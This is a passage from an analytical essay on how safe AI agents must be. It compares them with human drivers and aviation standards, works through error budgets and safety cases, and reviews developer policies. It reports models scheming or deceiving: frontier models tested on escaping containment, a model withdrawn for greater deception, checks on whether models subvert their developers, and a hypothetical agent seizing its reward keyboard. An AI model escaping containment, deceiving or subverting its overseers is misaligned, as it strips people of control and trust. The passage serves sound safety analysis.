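Koopman objects that total deaths can fall while harm shifts onto other people. Suppose 80 of every 100 people who die on the roads are in cars and 20 are pedestrians. If automated cars halved deaths in cars and doubled pedestrian deaths, the total would fall to 80, but twice as many pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars, would die. Waymo's figures show no sign of this, with 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. The data from Teoh and colleagues can't settle the question for cyclists, because they include only three such Waymo crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to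 3.7 times as high. The draft British principles go beyond average safety and address Koopman's objection directly by also forbidding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

Koopman also argues that a good average safety record doesn't excuse a negligent act. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't defend himself by pointing to thirty years of careful driving, and Koopman thinks the law should treat a company's computer driver the same way.

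In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and the US transport safety board opened an investigation. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and its model of an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. That is a good comparison of braking, but a careful person might also have driven past a school more slowly at drop-off time, and then the child might not have been hit at all. Adkins is right that one crash is almost no evidence of whether a fleet is safer than people, but it can still show that a car did something a careful driver wouldn't.

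Koopman's third worry is a defect that every car shares. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Austin's school district had reported about 20 such cases, several after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. No child was hurt, so someone comparing only crash rates would have had no reason to look for the defect. The episode also partly supports the yardstick's defenders, since one software update could reach the whole fleet.

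Teoh and colleagues accept much of this. They write that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a fleet safe, and that it is legitimate to compare the cars both with how people actually drive and with how well people could drive.

### One in a billion

Aviation regulators also began with the past record but used it differently. Airliner designers must show that each catastrophic failure condition, a system fault that would probably destroy the plane and kill those on board, is "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

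The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the accident record of earlier airliners, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of these involved failures of the plane's systems, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to be no worse, and assumed that a plane might have about 100 different catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the one per 10 million hours equally among them gives one per billion hours for each.

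The total is therefore the same as the EU's indicative figure for driverless vehicles, one in 10 million per hour, although the aviation figure counts accidents that can kill hundreds of people and the EU figure counts single deaths. Aviation also sets a separate limit for each failure, so a very reliable engine can't make up for a dangerous rudder. If only the total matters, a car that is excellent at junctions can make up for being poor around cyclists. Aircraft designers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

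No one can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by testing, because that would take three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers calculate the rate from how often parts fail and how many have to fail together. They don't apply the figure to software mistakes, because they have no trustworthy way to estimate such small probabilities for them. For software, they rely on strict rules for how companies develop and check the code. Most of what could go wrong with an AI agent is more like a software mistake than a worn-out part.

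### What carries over to other AI agents

The driving rules show that a human standard can work if it is defined precisely. Lawmakers had to choose which human driver to use as the standard, and researchers had to find mileage data for the comparison. The UN rules also require audits and monitoring, and ban reliance on real-time learning. That ban would be a problem for most of the agents in the mentor theorems, which keep learning as they work.

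This kind of evidence is harder to get for a grid agent. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's 64 crashes with about 900,000 human ones, so nearly all the uncertainty came from Waymo's data. With a grid agent, the human error rate is uncertain too, because the senior operator has made only 60,000 decisions in his career and may never have made a severe error.

Driving errors are also small enough to learn from. A bad crash kills a few people, and the roads stay open, so a company can log hundreds of millions of miles and improve its cars along the way. Kalra and Groves's argument against waiting depends on this, so it doesn't support releasing an agent whose first severe error could black out a continent, because there may be no later, better agent to make up for the loss.

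Driverless cars also do one familiar task, within limits that a regulator can check. The draft British principles say that a car should drive itself only within the conditions its designers intended. A company could set similar limits for an agent that handles routine switching in ordinary weather, and after a few years the agent might have a record worth comparing with that of the company's human operators. For an agent that takes on whatever its owner asks, there is no unit like the mile for measuring its record, and no large population of people who have done the same work.

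## What would a stronger standard require?

Aviation regulators arrived at one in a billion by deciding how many accidents they could accept and dividing that number among the things that might go wrong. A regulator could treat an AI fleet the same way. Let *B* be the number of severe errors that people will accept over some period, and *n* the number of decisions the fleet will make in that time. On average, the fleet stays within this harm budget if its error rate is no higher than

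$$p_{\max} = \frac{B}{n}$$

Suppose people will accept one severe error in ten years from the fleet that makes 100 million decisions a day. The fleet makes about 365 billion decisions in that time, so it can make at most about 2.7 severe errors per trillion decisions. Even the excellent mentor, who errs once in 10 million decisions, has an error rate about 36,500 times too high. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need about 1.1 trillion decisions without a severe error to show that the fleet meets this standard.

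| Severe errors people accept | Highest error rate | Error-free decisions needed to show it | Time at 100 million a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten a day | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 7 hours |
| One a year | 1 in 37 billion | 110 billion | 3 years |
| One in ten years | 1 in 365 billion | 1.1 trillion | 30 years |
| One in a thousand years | 1 in 37 trillion | 110 trillion | 3,000 years |

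In every row, the fleet has to run without an error for three times the target interval between errors. Nobody could confirm the ten-year standard this way until long after the fleet's release.

The budget should limit errors per year, because a fixed rate per decision allows more errors as the fleet grows. If the volume doubled every year for ten years, a rate of 2.7 in a trillion would produce about 100 severe errors over the decade, instead of the one expected at constant volume. Several companies with such fleets would also have to share a single budget.

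An average of one error every ten years means a 63% chance of at least one error in any given decade. People might tolerate that risk for blackouts, but not for irreversible harm. If they accepted a one in 10,000 chance of irreversible disaster per century, the allowed rate would be 100,000 times lower than one per decade.

### Evidence for a rate that nobody can observe

Testing can't confirm such rates directly, so the company also needs an argument. Engineers in some older dangerous industries write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can break one tiny rate into larger ones that the company can measure.

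Suppose the fleet proposes a dangerous action once in 10 million decisions, and every action has to pass a set of automatic checks before it reaches the grid. To stay within the ten-year budget, the checks may let through at most one dangerous action in 36,500. The company can test them with 110,000 dangerous actions. If they stop every one, the 3/*n* rule puts the upper bound on their miss rate at about one in 36,500. Confirming how often the fleet proposes something dangerous takes another 30 million decisions, or about seven hours, which is far more practical than 30 years.

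Tests with planted dangerous actions are reliable only if those actions resemble the real ones. If one in 1,000 real dangerous actions is of a kind no tester thought of and passes every check, the fleet will cause a severe error about every 100 days.

### Can many fallible judgements add up to a reliable one?

A designer could also try to improve on the mentor's judgement. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a goal he called reliability amplification, which is to use an unreliable decision-maker to build one that fails much less often. The simplest method is to ask many copies of the original decision-maker and take a majority vote.

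If each judge wrongly approves a dangerous plan 1% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five does so in about one in 100,000 cases. A majority of fifteen does so in about 0.6 in a trillion, which is within the ten-year budget. So fifteen ordinary judges could in theory make this error less than 1/100,000 as often as the excellent mentor.

The theory fails if the judges share errors. If one in 100 of a judge's mistakes is shared by every other judge, the vote goes wrong at least once in 10,000 times, however many judges there are, which is about 37 million times the allowed rate. The correlation formula leads to the same conclusion, and copies of one model are about the worst judges to choose. Voting also helps less on hard questions. On novel cases that each judge gets wrong 30% of the time, a majority of fifteen independent judges is still wrong 5% of the time.

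Christiano's related idea, security amplification, concerns inputs that cause a decision-maker to make mistakes, such as a persuasive but false argument. The designer splits a question into pieces and sends each piece in a short message to a different copy of the decision-maker. For a switching plan, one copy might check whether a crew is working on line 14, while another adds up the load on line 15. Messages this short leave little room for a manipulative argument. If each copy could receive only a million possible messages, testers could even try them all in advance, which nobody can do with ordinary text.

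But the steps may be dangerous only in combination, as OpenAI found with its long-running model, and reviewers who each see one step would miss the danger. They would also lack the context that lets a senior operator notice something odd about a plan.

### The control room as the benchmark

A company could instead require its agent to match the whole control room, which had a severe error rate of one in 100,000 in the earlier example. That standard is a hundred times stricter than matching the senior operator without his colleague and the relays.

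Institutions also have longer records than individuals. A thousand control rooms that each make 2,000 decisions a year would make 60 million decisions in thirty years. At a rate of one severe error per 100,000 decisions, they would make about 600 severe errors, enough to estimate the rate quite well and to study the errors themselves.

However, one in 100,000 is still about 3.7 million times the rate that the ten-year budget allows. Institutions also achieved their safety records partly by learning from accidents, so those records give little reason to trust institutions to prevent an accident that would leave nobody able to learn from it.

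### Making each error smaller

The total harm depends on more than the error rate. If *h* is the average harm from a severe error, then

$$\text{expected harm} = p \times n \times h$$

Better judgement lowers only *p*, but a company can also lower *h* by limiting what an agent can access. An agent with switching rights on one regional grid can't black out a continent by itself, however bad its judgement is.

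OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such limits for training the company's most capable models. The models run with restricted privileges, on virtual machines, in clusters cut off from the live internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models regularly try to break out, which tests the barriers against the abilities they have to withstand. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026) reports that this kind of training resumed on 1 October after a pause. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A limit on reach holds only until an agent finds a gap in it, so the protection it gives depends partly on the agent's skill.

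A company can also make the agent take reversible actions before irreversible ones. The grid agent might shift half the load to another line, wait for the meters to settle, and then shift the rest. If nine in ten of its severe errors would show up during the reversible step, this cuts severe errors by 90%. But some jobs have no reversible step, and switching a line back on doesn't undo a blackout that has already spread.

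Waiting helps only if someone can act on what they learn in the meantime. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule OpenAI adopted in August. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a concern, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A fleet that kept running for that hour would make 4.2 million more decisions. The company could hold every irreversible action for an hour, so that an alarm in one region stops the same action everywhere else. That delay would work for planned repairs but not for an overloaded line, which needs a faster response.

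### What do AI developers now require?

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for what it does, and frontier models are the most capable ones. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

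The guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave, contain it and monitor it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives more detail. Another team member must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the team must answer. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then decide whether to approve the run, and any one of them can veto it. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to the use of finished models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, extends the idea by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

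These are mostly rules about who checks what and who can stop a run. They are useful, but it is hard to tell from them how many severe errors OpenAI would accept. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, calls the guidelines far better than current practice. He doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on lists of known risks. He would also count an attempt to do harm as an incident even if something stopped it, which would make the record much more informative because attempts are more common than disasters.

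In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will test whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether tough tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Answering these questions doesn't require knowing how often a person would do the same.

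Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the policy now includes a risk report every three to six months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that the reports should cover a model's absolute risk even when its marginal risk is small. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what already exists, including other companies' models. Comparing a model only with its rivals can hide a large total risk. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, each adds only about one percentage point to a combined risk of 9.6%. Mowshowitz also stresses that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and he reads it as a plan more than a set of commitments.

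Existing work already states safety standards in absolute terms. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), which compares developers' plans, quotes a requirement that a developer explain how it has reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". But someone still has to decide what is acceptable. Governments have begun to define which harms count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) takes its scope from European and Californian law, and California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. That definition sets a threshold for the size of the harm but not for how often it may happen.

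Developers also compare new models with older ones. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. A developer that required only that each model be no worse than its predecessor could still release a long series of equally unsafe models.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) uses people as a benchmark for capability instead of safety. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, propose limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human abilities. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, they reason that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Such a limit could restore some of the safety that now comes from people being unable to carry out very complicated disasters.

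OpenAI wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold. It would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

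### What the extra caution costs

An agent that avoids everything new also avoids new things that would have helped. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their Golden Handcuffs agent can't achieve results that take more skill than any of its mentors has. They suggest that more powerful or adventurous mentors might help, if someone could formally verify that those mentors are safe.

Their mathematics also gives a rough idea of the price. The expected number of steps on which the agent calls a mentor because it expects trouble is at most

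$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

Here *L* is the size of the imagined penalty, γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and *w*<sub>μ</sub> is the weight the agent initially gives the true world-model. With γ at 0.99, a weight of one in 2¹⁰⁰ and *L* at 999, the upper limit is about 6.9 million calls. Guarding against an event that takes ten more bits to describe means raising *L* about a thousandfold, which raises the limit to about 7 billion. The true number could be far smaller. Ebtekar and Cohen say only experiments can show whether designers can find a good balance.

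When Cohen announced the pessimistic agent in 2020, he acknowledged the same problem. He wasn't sure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe, and he thought it might never become much better than people. It would also need more observations before it started to act. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented that in the worst case the agent may end up always deferring to its mentor.

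Cohen also thinks that an agent would need much less pessimism in practice than his theorem requires. Suppose an agent considers two theories, one in which its rewards depend on how satisfied its operators are and one in which they depend on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that believes the second theory has a reason to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that still takes the first theory seriously will expect this to upset the operators, so it will leave the keyboard alone. Cohen's argument seems plausible, but a designer who relies on it loses the theorem's guarantee.

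Caution also costs companies money and slows their work. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, and that stricter security has significantly delayed the company's research. Some of this spending is worthwhile. In the earlier example, each of the fleet's decisions brings in £6 but loses an average of £5 to severe errors. A check that costs £1 per decision and stops 99% of those errors would raise the average net gain from £1 to £4.95.

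But a second check like the first would also cost £1 per decision and save less than 5p. A company that cared only about its total cost would stop after the first, and its fleet would still make a severe error every ten days, 365 times as often as the ten-year budget allows. The company therefore has no financial reason to meet that budget, even if it pays for every accident.

Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's training runs. He thinks OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents, when it should train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz is more willing to accept some interference if OpenAI pays for the damage and can easily afford to, but he thinks the case may be very different if the damage has no limit.
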